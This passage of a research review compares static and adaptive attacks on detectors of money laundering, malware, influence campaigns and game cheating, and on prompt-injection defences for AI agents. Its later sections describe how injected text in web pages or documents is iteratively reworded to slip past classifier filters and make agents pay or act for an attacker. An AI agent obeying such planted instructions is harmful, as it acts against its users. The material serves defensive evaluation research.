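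The published scores are also single figures, with no estimate of how much they would vary between runs. This matters most for Multi-GIN. On HI-Small, Egressy and colleagues found that its F1 averaged 57.2%, with a standard deviation of 5.0 percentage points between runs. If the spread is similar here, the difference between two single runs has a standard deviation of about 7 points. F1 was 7.0 points lower with guided edits than with unguided ones, which could easily be chance. The total fall from the original, 13.3 points, is harder to explain by chance, and the tree-based monitor's 15.6-point fall is harder still.

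The starting score may also have been high by chance. Multi-GIN had an F1 of 63.7% on the original data, above the 57.2% that Egressy and colleagues reported for HI-Small and the 56.2% for HI-Medium. After the unguided edits, its F1 was 57.4%, about the same as their results on unedited data. Different settings could also explain the higher starting score, in which case the edits would have caused a real fall. Several runs on each version of the data would show which explanation is right.

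XGBoost's results are less likely to be due to chance in training. In tests by Altman and colleagues, its F1 on HI-Small with the added network features varied by only about 0.2 points between runs. But the editor also introduces chance, because a second run would produce different edits. To measure that variation, researchers would have to generate several edited versions with each method and test the detectors on all of them.

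The paper's tables also include no comparison with random edits, although Chen and colleagues report in the description of their code that the guided edits made detection harder than random baselines did. Without those results, it is unclear how much of the fall in Multi-GIN's AP from 0.638 to 0.538 came from the language model's choices and how much any edits would have caused.

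## Is random variation enough, and does training on optimised attacks help?

Random changes to an attack usually fool a detector less often than optimised ones, though the difference can shrink when the attacker can change a lot. Training a detector on optimised attacks makes it better at catching attacks of the same kind, and sometimes other kinds too.

Chen and colleagues found that unguided edits raised XGBoost's AP while monitor-guided edits lowered it. However, the two editors may have made different numbers of edits, and a fair comparison requires the same number from each.

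### Rerouting payments

Heijmans, Bilgi and colleagues made such a comparison in *Towards Adversarially Robust Multigraph Neural Networks for Financial Crime Analysis*. Their attacker can reroute a limited number of payments to different accounts, but each payment keeps its sender, amount and time. The random version reroutes the same number of payments to randomly chosen accounts.

There are far too many combinations of reroutings to try them all, so the optimised version starts its search with percentages instead of definite choices. Suppose A pays B. The program might set a 40% chance of rerouting this payment, to C three times out of four and otherwise to D. The detector then receives a blend: 60% of a payment to B, 30% to C and 10% to D. Small changes to these percentages change the detector's error smoothly, so the program can calculate which way to adjust them to increase the error.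 At the end, it uses the percentages to draw several sets of definite reroutings and keeps the most damaging set.

A bank might notice an attack that obviously changed the whole network. To reduce this risk, the program can penalise changes to the number of short cycles, in which two accounts pay each other or money circulates among three. A small penalty kept these counts much closer to the original and weakened the attack by less than one percentage point. The penalty does not help hide the attack from a bank that tracks other statistics.

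The first tests used artificial networks of 8,192 accounts and about 49,000 payments, in which the detector had to identify 11 patterns. When the attacker rerouted 10% of the payments, AP averaged over the patterns fell from 99% to 80%. Random rerouting lowered AP less for almost every pattern.

AP fell very unevenly across the patterns. For cycles of five and six accounts, it dropped from nearly perfect to below 60%, while for scatter-gather patterns it fell much less. It barely changed for two patterns, fan-out and a high number of outgoing payments, because the attacker cannot alter who sends a payment. If AP for those two stayed at about 99%, the other nine averaged only 76%.

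These figures may overstate how badly the detector did. The attack compares the detector's answers with the labels from before the rerouting, and Heijmans and colleagues describe no step that updates those labels. If rerouting a payment breaks a cycle, a detector that correctly stops reporting the cycle is marked wrong. About two-thirds of the accounts lie on a five-account cycle, so for this pattern the score measures how well the detector identifies the accounts that do not. If the attack puts one of those accounts on a new cycle, a detector that correctly reports it is also marked wrong. Random rerouting has the same flaw, but a program that searches for mismatches between answers and labels will find more of them.

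### Rerouting only the launderers' payments

The main tests on AMLworld largely avoid this problem. The attacker can reroute only laundering payments, and only to accounts that send or receive illicit money at some point, so the rerouted payments are still laundering. The HI-Small test set contains 1,611 laundering payments and 6,357 criminal accounts.

The optimised attack cut Multi-GIN's AP by up to a fifth of its original value as the budget rose to half of the laundering payments. With a budget of 5% (about 80 payments in HI-Small) or less, AP fell by less than 5%. Random rerouting reduced AP less at every budget from 2% up, and the difference grew with the budget.

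Optimising the attack did not always help much. Against Multi-PNA on HI-Small, rerouting half of the laundering payments lowered AP by about 3% with the optimised attack and 2% with the random one. On LI-Small, the falls were 24% and 4%. Multi-PNA may be hard to evade on HI-Small, or the search may have missed better reroutings. Each result comes from a single trained detector, so another training run could give different figures.

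The launderers in these tests are too powerful in some ways, because they act as one group that can use every criminal account in the data. Their money also does not have to reach its original destination, so some of the attacks might not achieve what a launderer wants. They are too weak in other ways, since they cannot open accounts, split payments or change amounts and times.

Heijmans and colleagues also let the attacker reroute any payment, honest or not, to any account. When the attacker could reroute 10% of all payments, AP on four AMLworld data sets fell by 39–70% with the optimised attack and by 19–64% with the random one. On the two larger data sets, the drops from the two attacks differed by no more than six percentage points. But 10% of the test payments in HI-Small is about 86,000, roughly a hundred times as many as the launderers could reroute in the stricter test. Random changes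 on that scale can greatly lower a detector's score, but the drop is little evidence of what launderers could do.

### Random changes can give the wrong ranking

*REPLICANT* (2026) tested Android malware detectors and found a much larger difference. It used only malicious apps that every detector caught in their original form, so each detector would have scored perfectly on the unaltered apps. Two attackers then altered the apps, with up to 20 attempts to get each one past the detector. One chose changes at random, while the other had learned which changes to make by practising on a substitute detector of the same type.

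| Detector | Apps that evaded it after random changes | Apps that evaded it after learned changes |
|---|---|---|
| DRMD | 16.8% | 90.2% |
| SecSVM | 54.3% | 98.2% |
| DeepDrebin | 57.9% | 96.5% |
| Random forest | 70.7% | 93.3% |
| Linear SVM | 74.2% | 99.1% |
| HCC | 81.6% | 98.7% |
| RAMDA | 82.6% | 99.9% |
| Average | 62.6% | 96.6% |

A buyer who tested the detectors only with random changes would overestimate DRMD's advantage and prefer SecSVM to the random forest. DRMD leads the next best detector by 37 points against random changes but by only 3 against learned changes, and the random forest does better than SecSVM against the learned changes.

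Even the random attacks involved some selection. The random attacker could keep trying until something worked, and in the Delft study, the researchers drew 50 random versions of the rerouting for AMLworld and kept the most damaging. Without that selection, random attacks would probably have been less effective.

An optimised attack can also be no better than a random one. In the same malware tests, an earlier published attack that searched for changes using the substitute's confidence scores got 61.5% of apps past the detector, slightly fewer than random changes did.

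### Training on the attacks

Adversarial training uses the search for attacks to improve the detector. In each round, a program searches for attacks that fool the current detector, and the detector then trains on them with the correct labels. The next round searches again, because the old attacks may no longer work. The aim is to find the detector settings θ that solve

minimise over θ: [the maximum error of detector θ over all attacks within the budget]

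The program can only approximate the maximum, so the detector trains on the strongest attacks the search happens to find.

Heijmans and colleagues trained detectors this way on the artificial networks and then ran a new search against each finished detector. With 10% of payments rerouted, AP was about 88%, compared with 80% without the training, and it stayed near 99% when nobody attacked. The training therefore recovered about two-fifths of the loss. Detectors trained on attacks with a budget of only 0.5% did almost as well as those trained on attacks with a budget of 10%.

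On AMLworld, the training budget mattered more. A detector trained on attacks that rerouted 20% of the laundering payments lost no more AP when the attacker rerouted 50% than when it rerouted 20%. It lost about as much as an ordinary detector did under random rerouting. A detector trained with a 10% budget did worse on HI-Small at every level of attack. Neither detector lost more than 1.3 percentage points of AP on unaltered data.

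Protection against the unrestricted attacker caused a larger drop in AP on unaltered data, of 2.0 to 6.5 points. On two of the four data sets, the hardened detector did worse than the ordinary one until the attacker rerouted more than 2% of all payments. A bank that expects only small attacks would be better off with the ordinary detector.

These tests were adaptive because the search targeted the hardened detector, but they used the same search method and allowed the same changes as training. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) points out that such searches are not guaranteed to find an attack close to the worst possible, which undermines confidence in a detector when it later faces attacks that differ from those it trained on. The Delft researchers warn that a detector hardened against rerouting may still be vulnerable to changes in amounts or times.

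Adversarial training can also look better than it is on network data if the accounts or papers in the test were already part of the network during training, as they were in many earlier studies. *Adversarial Training for Graph Neural Networks* (2023) proves that perfect robustness is then trivial to achieve, because a model can memorise the original network and ignore whatever the attacker changes. The Delft study avoids this problem on the artificial networks by generating separate ones for testing, and on AMLworld by splitting the payments by time.

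### Protection that does not carry over

Li, Akil and Bertino (2026), in *Can Drift-Adaptive Malware Detectors Be Made Robust?*, hardened a Windows malware detector against two kinds of attack. The first changes the numerical features the detector uses to represent a program, with full knowledge of how the detector works. The second changes the program itself and uses only the detector's scores. The best defences cut the success rate of the first from 100% to 3.2% and of the second from 13% to 5.1%, but each defence protected only against the kind of attack used to train it.

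In an earlier study, *On The Empirical Effectiveness of Unrealistic Adversarial Hardening Against Realistic Adversarial Attacks*, Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and colleagues (2022) found that training on unrealistic attacks sometimes does protect detectors against realistic ones. They trained detectors on attacks that take little compute to generate and ignore real-world limits, such as network traffic with impossible byte counts, then tested them on realistic attacks. The table shows how many of the realistic attacks the detectors classified correctly.

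| Task | No hardening | Hardened on cheap attacks | Hardened on realistic attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic from the Neris botnet | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| Film reviews | 5.5% | 9.3% | 17.7% |
| Windows malware | 76.3% | 76.8% | 95.2% |

To explain the difference, Dyrmishi and colleagues compared the directions in which unrealistic and realistic attacks moved an example, on a scale where 1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated directions. The similarity was 0.88 to 0.97 for three botnets, and for one of them, Neris, both kinds of attack relied mostly on the same feature, the number of bytes sent from one port. For malware, the similarity was only 0.39. For film reviews it was 0.89, but the realistic attacks were more varied, so the unrealistic ones prepared the detector for only some of them. Generating four times as many unrealistic attacks did not help with either text or malware.

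The perfect botnet scores may overstate the detectors' robustness. The realistic attack uses a detector's gradients to decide what to change, and adversarial training can make those gradients misleading without making the detector robust. *Learning to Verify* (2026) warns about this problem, known as gradient masking, and recommends attacking detectors in several ways.

### Agents and detectors that train against each other

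If hardening a detector works only against familiar attacks, one response is to train it on a wider variety. Tian and Rizoiu (2026), in *Co-Evolving Behavioral Agents and Detectors for Adaptive Information Operations*, tried this on information operations, in which states run social-media accounts that pose as ordinary users. They used 20 campaigns from Twitter's archive, 12 for training and eight for testing, along with real accounts with similar activity that belonged to no campaign.

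Detectors generalised poorly from one state actor to another even before anyone tried to evade them. When researchers trained and tested detectors on the same actor's campaigns, the average F1 was 0.84 to 0.92. When they tested on a different actor's campaigns, it fell to 0.52 to 0.55, close to the 0.5 that guessing gives on these balanced tests.

Tian and Rizoiu then built simulated accounts, or agents, to train against. For each post, an agent chooses an emotion, whether to write something or retweet, and how long to wait. A language model turns these choices into text. The detector reads the posts one at a time and decides whether to wait, flag the account or let it pass. It gains a point for a correct decision and loses one for a false alarm, two for a missed agent and a small amount for waiting.

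All the agents started as copies of the archived accounts, but some had already been trained to attract reactions and others to evade a separate detector. During the game, an agent's goal was evasion, engagement or both. Combining the three starting points with the three goals gave nine games, in which the agent and detector took turns to learn, sometimes training against earlier versions of each other so as not to forget old tactics. In a tenth game, the agent never changed.

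Finally, Tian and Rizoiu tested every agent against every detector and ranked the agents by how often they evaded detection. They then trained a new detector, IO-AI, on all the agents, starting with the easiest to detect. The table shows its F1 scores against agents from the games, grouped by how the agents started, and on real campaigns by actors missing from the training data.

| Detector's training | Agents that began as copies | Agents that began as engagement-seekers | Agents that began as evaders | Real campaigns by new actors |
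|---|---|---|---|---|
| Archived campaigns only | 0.47 | 0.65 | 0.28 | 0.62 |
| Games with copies | 0.75 | 0.67 | 0.31 | 0.64 |
| Games with engagement-seekers | 0.61 | 0.86 | 0.44 | 0.66 |
| Games with evaders | 0.58 | 0.72 | 0.69 | 0.67 |
| All ten games, random order | 0.76 | 0.82 | 0.70 | 0.74 |
| All ten games, easy to hard (IO-AI) | 0.83 | 0.87 | 0.78 | 0.81 |

Detectors trained on one kind of agent mostly learned to catch that kind. Training against copies raised F1 on copies from 0.47 to 0.75, but F1 on evaders only from 0.28 to 0.31. On real campaigns by new actors, detectors trained on one kind of agent scored at most 0.05 higher than the detector trained on the archive, a difference about the size of the variation between training runs.

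IO-AI did better everywhere. Its F1 of 0.81 on real campaigns is the most convincing result, because it can't be explained by marks left by the agents' generator. However, IOHunter, a published detector that uses links between accounts, scored 0.79 without adversarial training. Adversarial training may be only one of several ways to close this coverage gap. IO-AI's scores against agents are less informative, since it had trained against those same agents.

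Tian and Rizoiu also checked whether the detector had learned the language model's writing style. Removing the text features, or rewriting the honest accounts' posts with the same model, changed the main results by no more than two percentage points. These checks rule out wording as the main clue, but do not test for artefacts in the timing of the agents' posts.

### Attacking the finished detector again

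A detector trained on optimised attacks may have learned patterns specific to the attackers it was trained against. Experiments with the game of Go show why researchers need to train new attackers to test it. *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) tested three defences for Go programs that play far better than any human but lose to certain odd strategies. Some of the defences stopped the known attacks, but none withstood newly trained opponents, most of which had found new versions of the same basic attack.

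Tian and Rizoiu ran this kind of test on four of their detectors. They froze each detector and trained new agents for 100 rounds to evade it, again from three starting points. Each cell in the table gives the share of agent accounts the detector missed, first for the old agents and then for the new ones.

| Frozen detector | Copies | Engagement-seekers | Evaders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Archived campaigns only | 0.41 → 0.78 | 0.28 → 0.52 | 0.46 → 0.81 |
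| Games with evaders | 0.33 → 0.64 | 0.24 → 0.41 | 0.19 → 0.31 |
| All ten games, random order | 0.22 → 0.37 | 0.17 → 0.26 | 0.21 → 0.34 |
| IO-AI | 0.15 → 0.23 | 0.12 → 0.18 | 0.16 → 0.22 |

At worst, the detector trained on the archive missed 81% of the new agents, the one trained in games with evaders missed 64%, and IO-AI missed 23%. If the researchers had started the new attack only from evaders, the detector trained in games with evaders would have seemed to miss at most 31% instead of 64%.

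New agents raised IO-AI's miss rate by only 6 to 8 percentage points, so most of its advantage did not depend on recognising the old agents. This is good evidence of robustness to attackers of this kind, but 23% is not the worst case, because the new agents had only 100 rounds to learn and could change only the emotion, type and timing of their posts. A penalty also kept the agents that started as copies close to the archived behaviour. In the original games, copies without this penalty escaped detection 5 to 8 percentage points more often.

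IO-AI also flagged about 10% of honest accounts in the researchers' tests. Because such operations are rare on a real platform, most of the accounts it flagged there would be honest, and a detector with that many false alarms can be unusable even if it resists evasion.

### What evasion costs the attacker

Operators of propaganda accounts want people to share their posts, and this can make the accounts easier to detect. Agents rewarded only for engagement learned to be more emotional and to retweet quickly. The most successful ones retweeted about once a minute, compared with once every ten minutes for the copies. The archived accounts had also attracted attention through fast, emotional retweeting, so a detector trained on them could already recognise the pattern. Its performance rose from 0.73 to 0.92 as the agents trained for engagement.

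Results varied between individual agents. Of the three agents that sought only engagement, two became easier for the frozen detector to catch, but the one with the largest gain in engagement survived slightly more often than the copies did. Some agents also combined evasion with engagement. One that started as an evader gained about 11 predicted reactions per post when rewarded for both goals, and lost only 3 of its 32 percentage points of extra survival. The reactions are a model's predictions, and real users might respond differently.

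Park, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Reinforcement Learning Framework for ESP Cheater Simulation*, measured the same kind of trade-off in computer games. Their cheaters can see hidden information, such as the dealer's face-down card in blackjack. If D is the detector's estimate of the chance that a player is cheating, the cheater tries to maximise:

average winnings + λ × average of log(1 − D)

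The second term is a penalty that grows as D rises, and λ sets its weight. At low λ, the cheater uses the hidden information freely, but as λ increases, it plays more like an honest player and wins less.

When the cheater had reduced the detector's AUC to 0.6, not far above guessing, the cheater still kept about 30% to 40% of the advantage that cheating can bring. In blackjack, an honest player lost an average of 0.03 of the initial bet per hand and an unrestrained cheater won 0.70, so keeping 30% to 40% of that difference would mean winning roughly 0.19 to 0.26 per hand. The detector therefore removed most of the cheater's advantage, even though it could barely identify the cheater from a single hand.

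A detector could do better by averaging its scores over many hands. If the scores followed normal distributions with equal variance and the hands were independent, an AUC of 0.6 for one hand would rise to about 0.90 for 25. Park and colleagues suggest examining behaviour over several games, though a cheater who knew this would presumably cheat less often.

Park and colleagues also compared a detector that kept learning with one that stayed fixed. At the same level of detectability, the cheater earned more against the fixed one. Training against a changing cheater also improved detection of a cheater who did not try to hide. In a simple game of collecting items on a grid, AUC on this cheater rose from 0.80 to 0.94. They attribute the improvement to the variety of behaviour the changing cheater tried while it was learning. *REPLICANT* applies the same idea to malware, training detectors on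 every evasive app found while the attacker learns instead of only those made by the finished attacker.

### Robust, or familiar with one more generator?

Training on optimised attacks has made a detector more robust if the detector also withstands attacks it did not train on. New attacks from the same search are a limited test because they can miss the same weaknesses as the training attacks. Attacks with different starting points or permitted changes are a stronger test because training is less likely to have prepared the detector for them by accident. Real cases from outside the generator show whether the detector has learned anything that applies beyond the simulation.

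By this standard, IO-AI has the strongest claim to robustness. It held up against new agents with three different starting points, and its detection of real campaigns by new actors improved, though it has not been tested against agents that can change more than their posting habits. The detectors trained in games with only one kind of agent come much closer to having just learned to recognise one more generator.

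The hardened laundering detectors fall somewhere in between. They withstood new searches for ways to reroute payments, but both the laundering and the normal activity came from the same simulator as their training data. Edits like those of Chen and colleagues would be a useful next test because they change more than the recipient of a payment. If a detector hardened only against rerouting kept its advantage over an ordinary one on these edits, it would probably have learned something more general about laundering.

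## How large is the gap for prompt-injection defences?

Defences that try to recognise malicious text lose much of their protection when attackers can revise that text. In the clearest case, the PIGuard classifier stopped every fixed attack in a test, but 28% of adaptive attacks succeeded. Defences that limit what an AI agent can do lost far less, although some also kept the agent from doing its job. These tests report the attack success rate, so, unlike recall, a higher number is worse for the defender.

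### One template, 389 cases

Prompt injection works because AI agents cannot always tell the user's instructions from instructions planted in text such as a hotel review or an invoice.

AgentDojo, a popular benchmark, combines user tasks with attackers' goals. Ma and colleagues built AutoDojo partly on AgentDojo's banking, workplace-chat and travel tasks, where 57 user tasks and 21 attack goals make 389 cases. The standard attack puts every goal into the same hand-written message, so the 389 cases test only one template. *RAISED* (2026), which presents a defence, describes AgentDojo and two similar benchmarks, InjecAgent and AgentDyn, as static in this sense, and claims robustness only against static attacks.

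*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) used adaptive attacks to break twelve defences against prompt injection and related attacks. Attack success rates were above 90% for most of the defences, although the rates originally reported for most of them were near zero.

AutoDojo tests what an attacker with fewer resources can achieve. The attacker does not know which defence the agent uses and sees only how often each version of the injected text works. A language model revises the text for six rounds, and AutoDojo reports the best new version. The same text has to work whatever the user asks for, because a real attacker would rarely know the request in advance.

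### Results by type of defence

Ma and colleagues tested ten defences of three types:

- Prompt-level defences leave the text intact, but mark it as untrusted or remind the agent not to obey it.
- Filters remove suspicious text before the agent reads it.
- System-level defences restrict the agent's actions.

The table shows attack success rates against an agent running on GPT-4o-mini, an older OpenAI model. The "better of the two" column shows the success rate if the attacker uses whichever attack worked better in each of the three task areas. The last column shows how many user tasks the agent completed when nobody attacked it.

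| Defence | Type | Static attack | Adaptive attack | Better of the two | User tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 58.6% | 52.4% | 59.9% | 66.7% |
| Reminder | Prompt-level | 39.3% | 40.4% | 42.9% | 68.4% |
| Spotlighting | Prompt-level | 51.7% | 46.8% | 52.7% | 59.6% |
| PromptGuard | Filter | 54.2% | 49.4% | 56.3% | 63.2% |
| PIGuard | Filter | 0.0% | 28.0% | 28.0% | 43.9% |
| ProtectAI | Filter | 7.2% | 15.4% | 15.4% | 47.4% |
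| DataFilter | Filter | 12.6% | 33.4% | 33.4% | 64.9% |
| Progent | System-level | 8.2% | 7.7% | 10.0% | 63.2% |
| DRIFT | System-level | 2.6% | 6.4% | 6.4% | 49.1% |
| CaMeL | System-level | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 26.3% |
| ROPE | System-level | 6.4% | 4.4% | 6.4% | 59.6% |

The three filters that worked well against the static attack all did much worse against the adaptive one. PIGuard's failure was even larger in banking than on average. It stopped every static attack there but lowered the adaptive success rate only from 67% to 56%.

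The prompt-level defences and PromptGuard show almost no gap, but only because they gave little protection even against static attacks. A small gap is a good sign only if the static attack success rate was also low.

Static scores also poorly predicted how the defences would rank under adaptive attack. PIGuard tied with CaMeL for first place on the static attack, but did worse than ProtectAI and all four system-level defences on the adaptive one. The static attack had similar success rates against ProtectAI, Progent and ROPE, between 6% and 8%, yet the adaptive attack succeeded twice as often against ProtectAI as against Progent.

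Progent held up well. Choosing the better attack in each area raised the attacker's success rate only from 8.2% to 10.0%, a difference of seven cases. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026) tested Progent separately and found success rates of 4.2% for the standard attack and 2.6% for an adaptive one. That test tried only one hand-made adaptive attack, so it is weak evidence of what a search would find.

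AutoDojo may also overstate the robustness of Progent and DRIFT. Both use a second language model to determine what the agent is allowed to do. To save money, Ma and colleagues ran the search against versions with a cheaper second model, then tested the resulting attacks on the real versions. An attacker who could run the search against the real versions might find more effective attacks.

The results on AgentDyn, which covers coding, shopping and everyday tasks, were broadly similar. On GPT-4o-mini, the adaptive attack raised the success rate from 6.6% to 14.8% against PIGuard and from 8.2% to 19.1% against ProtectAI. Against Progent, it again did no better than the static attack.

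### Why limits on actions hold up better

A filter checks whether text looks like an attack, and the attacker controls how the text looks. In one banking case that Ma and colleagues traced, PIGuard removed most of the fixed message but passed the revised version untouched because no sentence in it read as an instruction. The agent then made the payment the attacker wanted.

Most system-level defences do not have to recognise the attack. Progent derives a set of permitted actions from the user's request. ROPE checks where sensitive details came from. It can block a payment if the account number came from an untrusted document instead of the user, however the document is worded. CaMeL plans the work from the user's request alone and makes similar checks.

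DRIFT supports this explanation. It restricts actions too, but it also uses a language model to check whether an instruction conflicts with the user's task, so it is partly a filter. The adaptive attack more than doubled the success rate against it, though only to 6.4%.

Filters did worst when the user left the agent a lot of freedom. With PIGuard on GPT-4o-mini, the adaptive attack succeeded in 17% of cases where the user had specified the whole task, but 54% of cases where the user told the agent to do whatever a document said. In the second group, following instructions in a document is the agent's job, so the attacker's text doesn't have to stand out as much. The 54% figure comes from only 24 cases, built from four user tasks.

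The three system-level defences in this comparison kept attack success rates at or below 11% in every group on the three main models. On a fourth model, DeepSeek-v4-Flash, the adaptive attack succeeded against Progent in 5 of the 24 cases where the user did not specify the action.

*Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) excludes system-level defences from its tests on the grounds that current benchmarks are unsuitable for comparing them with other types. In some tasks, an agent that plans everything in advance never needs to act on the text containing the attack. In others, it cannot finish the task without information that the defence blocks. The choice of tasks may therefore explain some of the advantage of system-level defences in AutoDojo.

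He and colleagues instead trained a language model to check whether each action follows from the user's request. The best of six adaptive attacks on their defence succeeded in 3 of 40 cases on one model and 2 of 40 on another. This suggests that comparing actions with the request can help even without hard restrictions, though so far only the defence's designers have reported results for it.

### Two cheap ways to get a low static score

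Ma and colleagues point out that static attacks may rarely succeed against a defence even if it isn't robust. This can happen when the defence is tested on an agent that already resists the attack. On Claude Haiku 4.5 with no defence, the static attack succeeded in only 0.3% of cases, so even a useless defence would look nearly perfect. The adaptive attack succeeded in only 1.8%, which leaves little room to measure the effect of any defence.

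The gap also depends on the model. PIGuard's static rate was 0% on all five models, but its adaptive rate was 28.0% on GPT-4o-mini and between 0.8% and 10.5% on the other four. This high rate on GPT-4o-mini partly reflects how easily that model follows planted instructions.

A defence can also block more attacks by removing more harmless text, just as a bank can catch more launderers by flagging more honest customers. PIGuard removed harmless text that the agent needed, which cut the share of user tasks completed from 66.7% to 43.9% on GPT-4o-mini and from 89.5% to 45.6% on DeepSeek-v4-Flash.

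CaMeL's perfect score on GPT-4o-mini has the same weakness, because the agent completed only 26.3% of its tasks. With Progent on AgentDyn, both tested models completed less than 7% of their tasks, so Progent's resistance there has little value. An agent that completes few tasks isn't necessarily safe either. With ProtectAI on AgentDyn, the GPT-4o-mini agent completed 1.7% of its users' tasks, but the adaptive attack succeeded in 19.1% of cases.

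ROPE offered the best balance between security and task completion across the two benchmarks. It kept the success rate of adaptive attacks on GPT-4o-mini below 5% on both, and the agent completed nearly as many tasks as it did without a defence. AutoDojo and ROPE share four authors, so an independent test would be useful, although two of the four also worked on PIGuard, which did badly.

### Why the adaptive attack sometimes did worse

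With no defence, the adaptive attack succeeded less often than the static one, at 52.4% compared with 58.6% on GPT-4o-mini and 34.7% compared with 50.4% on Gemini 2.5 Flash. The static message is a blunt command, which works well on an undefended agent. Subtler text is better at passing a filter, but the agent is less likely to act on it. The adaptive attacker could not fall back on the blunt command because AutoDojo bans reusing existing attacks, to isolate what the search adds.

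Another result shows that the search does not find the best attack. When Ma and colleagues gave the attacker more information, including PIGuard's internal scores, the success rate fell from 28.0% to 23.4%. The search concentrated on getting past the filter and produced text that the agent often ignored. Under the check that Carlini and colleagues proposed for image classifiers, an attacker with more information should do at least as well.

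Doubling the number of rounds to twelve raised the success rate to 30.8%, so the 28% is better read as a minimum for attackers of this kind than as PIGuard's worst case. All these figures come from single runs, so differences of a few points may be due to chance.

### How much of the increase comes from adaptation?

He and colleagues found an even larger increase for PIGuard. They tested seven defences on two small open models, using five static attacks and six adaptive ones, and compared the most successful attack of each kind. On Qwen3-4B, the average attack success rate across the seven defences rose from 21.7% with static attacks to 41.8% with adaptive ones. The table shows the three defences with the lowest attack success rates under static attacks.

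| Defence on Qwen3-4B | How it works | Best static attack | Best adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 46.2% | 57.5% |
| PIGuard | Classifies the text the agent reads | 5.7% | 50.0% |
| MELON | Compares the agent's behaviour with that of a hidden second run | 6.0% | 30.0% |
| MetaSecAlign | Trains the model to ignore instructions in outside text | 4.5% | 25.0% |

The two columns are not directly comparable, however. He and colleagues ran the static attacks on 420 cases, but the adaptive attacks on only 40, to save computing time. They chose those 40 because simple attacks had worked on them when the agent had no defence. Even static attacks would therefore probably succeed more often on the 40 cases than on the 420.

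The attack success rate against the undefended agent rose by 11 points, although there was no defence to adapt to. As a rough estimate, easier cases and generally stronger attacks could therefore account for about half of the average 20-point rise. PIGuard's 44-point rise is much harder to explain this way. Running the static attacks on the same 40 cases would show how much of these rises comes from the choice of cases. With so few cases, the true rate behind the 50% figure could plausibly be anywhere from about 35% to 65%.

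The two studies found different effects of PIGuard on adaptive attacks. In AutoDojo, it roughly halved the attacks' success rate on GPT-4o-mini. In the tests by He and colleagues, the average success rate of six adaptive attacks was slightly higher with PIGuard (33.8%) than without it (32.1%). Ma and colleagues applied the classifier to each sentence, while He and colleagues describe filters that classify each piece of retrieved text as a whole. Classifying each sentence may block more attacks, which would also fit the much larger drop in completed tasks with that version.

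### Starting from real attacks

The gap remains even when real attacks replace a template. *BrowseSafe++* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) presents a benchmark of 38,675 web pages with planted instructions. On 32,187 of these pages, the instructions are ones that a deployed browser agent encountered on live websites. The attacks are far more varied than AgentDojo's single message, with 24 types in 18 places on a page.

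The researchers then built BrowseSafe-Adapt, which starts with one of these attacks and revises it after each failure, for up to 64 attempts in all. The attacker can study what the agent did on each attempt, so it gets much more feedback than in AutoDojo. The table shows results on 1,024 tasks. Some attacks are meant only to change the agent's answer, and others to change something in an application, such as a file or a message.

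| Agent's model | Original attack | After up to 64 attempts | Attacks on the answer | Attacks on an application |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 2.1% | 30.7% | 40.6% | 7.9% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.5% | 65.2% | 81.4% | 28.5% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.6% | 78.8% | 86.0% | 59.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 2.9% | 92.9% | 96.9% | 83.5% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 4.0% | 93.6% | 98.0% | 82.1% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 2.9% | 95.0% | 96.9% | 90.0% |
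| Kimi K2 | 0.6% | 95.4% | 97.0% | 91.4% |

The last two columns are also success rates after up to 64 attempts. In AutoDojo, the attacker had six rounds and little feedback, and succeeded against Claude Haiku 4.5 only 1.8% of the time. That rate was clearly not a worst case for this model, though the extra attempts and feedback may not explain the whole difference, because the tasks and goals also differ between the two tests.

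The original attacks had only one attempt each, whereas the revised ones had up to 64. An agent may respond differently to the same text each time, so some of the increase could come from trying again. If p is the average chance that the unchanged text works on a single attempt, and attempts are independent, then repeating it n times would succeed on at most this share of tasks:

1 − (1 − p)^n

The share of tasks on which repetition succeeds would be lower if some tasks were harder than others, because extra attempts help little when the chance of success is close to zero. For GPT-5.5, p is about 0.0049, so repeating the same text 64 times would succeed on at most 27% of tasks. The observed rate was 65%, so revising the text added at least 38 percentage points. For Claude Sonnet 5, the limit is 73%, above the observed 31%, so we cannot tell from this calculation whether revision helped. Replaying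 the original text 64 times would provide a direct comparison.

### What a detector costs the attacker

*BrowseSafe++* also trained detectors on its collection and used one to screen pages for an agent running on Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite. The detector blocked 94.5% of the pages with the original attacks and flagged 6.9% of clean pages. The next table shows how often attackers succeeded with and without it.

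| Attempts allowed | Without the detector | With the detector |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (the original attack) | 4.0% | 1.4% |
| 8 | 78.9% | 60.4% |
| 64 | 93.6% | 84.2% |

The detector caught nearly all the fixed attacks but failed to stop a persistent attacker on most tasks. It was trained on thousands of real attacks, so a short list of templates can't explain its failure. In 848 of the 862 successful attacks, the page passed the detector. In the other 14, the detector blocked the page but the attacker still achieved the goal.

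The detector did raise attackers' average number of attempts from 9.7 to 17.0, counting each failed search as 64 attempts. It also reduced the share of ordinary tasks the agent completed from 97.9% to 91.2%. Whether the extra protection is worth this loss depends on the resources an attacker needs for each attempt.

### What carries over to banks and networks

The AutoDojo results suggest that laundering and intrusion detectors, too, are most vulnerable when they rely on features that the attacker can change freely. A launderer can change the pattern of transactions by adding an intermediate account or splitting a payment, much as an attacker can reword a text, but the money must still reach its destination.

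The size of the gap for prompt-injection defences does not carry over to detectors of money laundering or network intrusion. A prompt-injection attacker can reword the same instruction in countless ways with almost no effort or expense. A launderer needs accounts, pays fees and may lose money to delays, while an intruder's traffic has to work with the machines it targets. The success rate of a prompt-injection attack also depends on whether the agent obeys text that gets past the defence, whereas a laundering payment succeeds once it escapes detection.

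Trying again is also easy in prompt injection. If an attempt on a web page fails, the attacker can usually edit the page and wait for the next visitor. A launderer whose scheme fails may lose the account, the money or both, so even eight attempts may be unrealistic, let alone 64. The first row of the last table may better describe a launderer who gets only one chance and has nothing to practise on. But an attacker with a good substitute for the detector could do most of the searching before the first real attempt.

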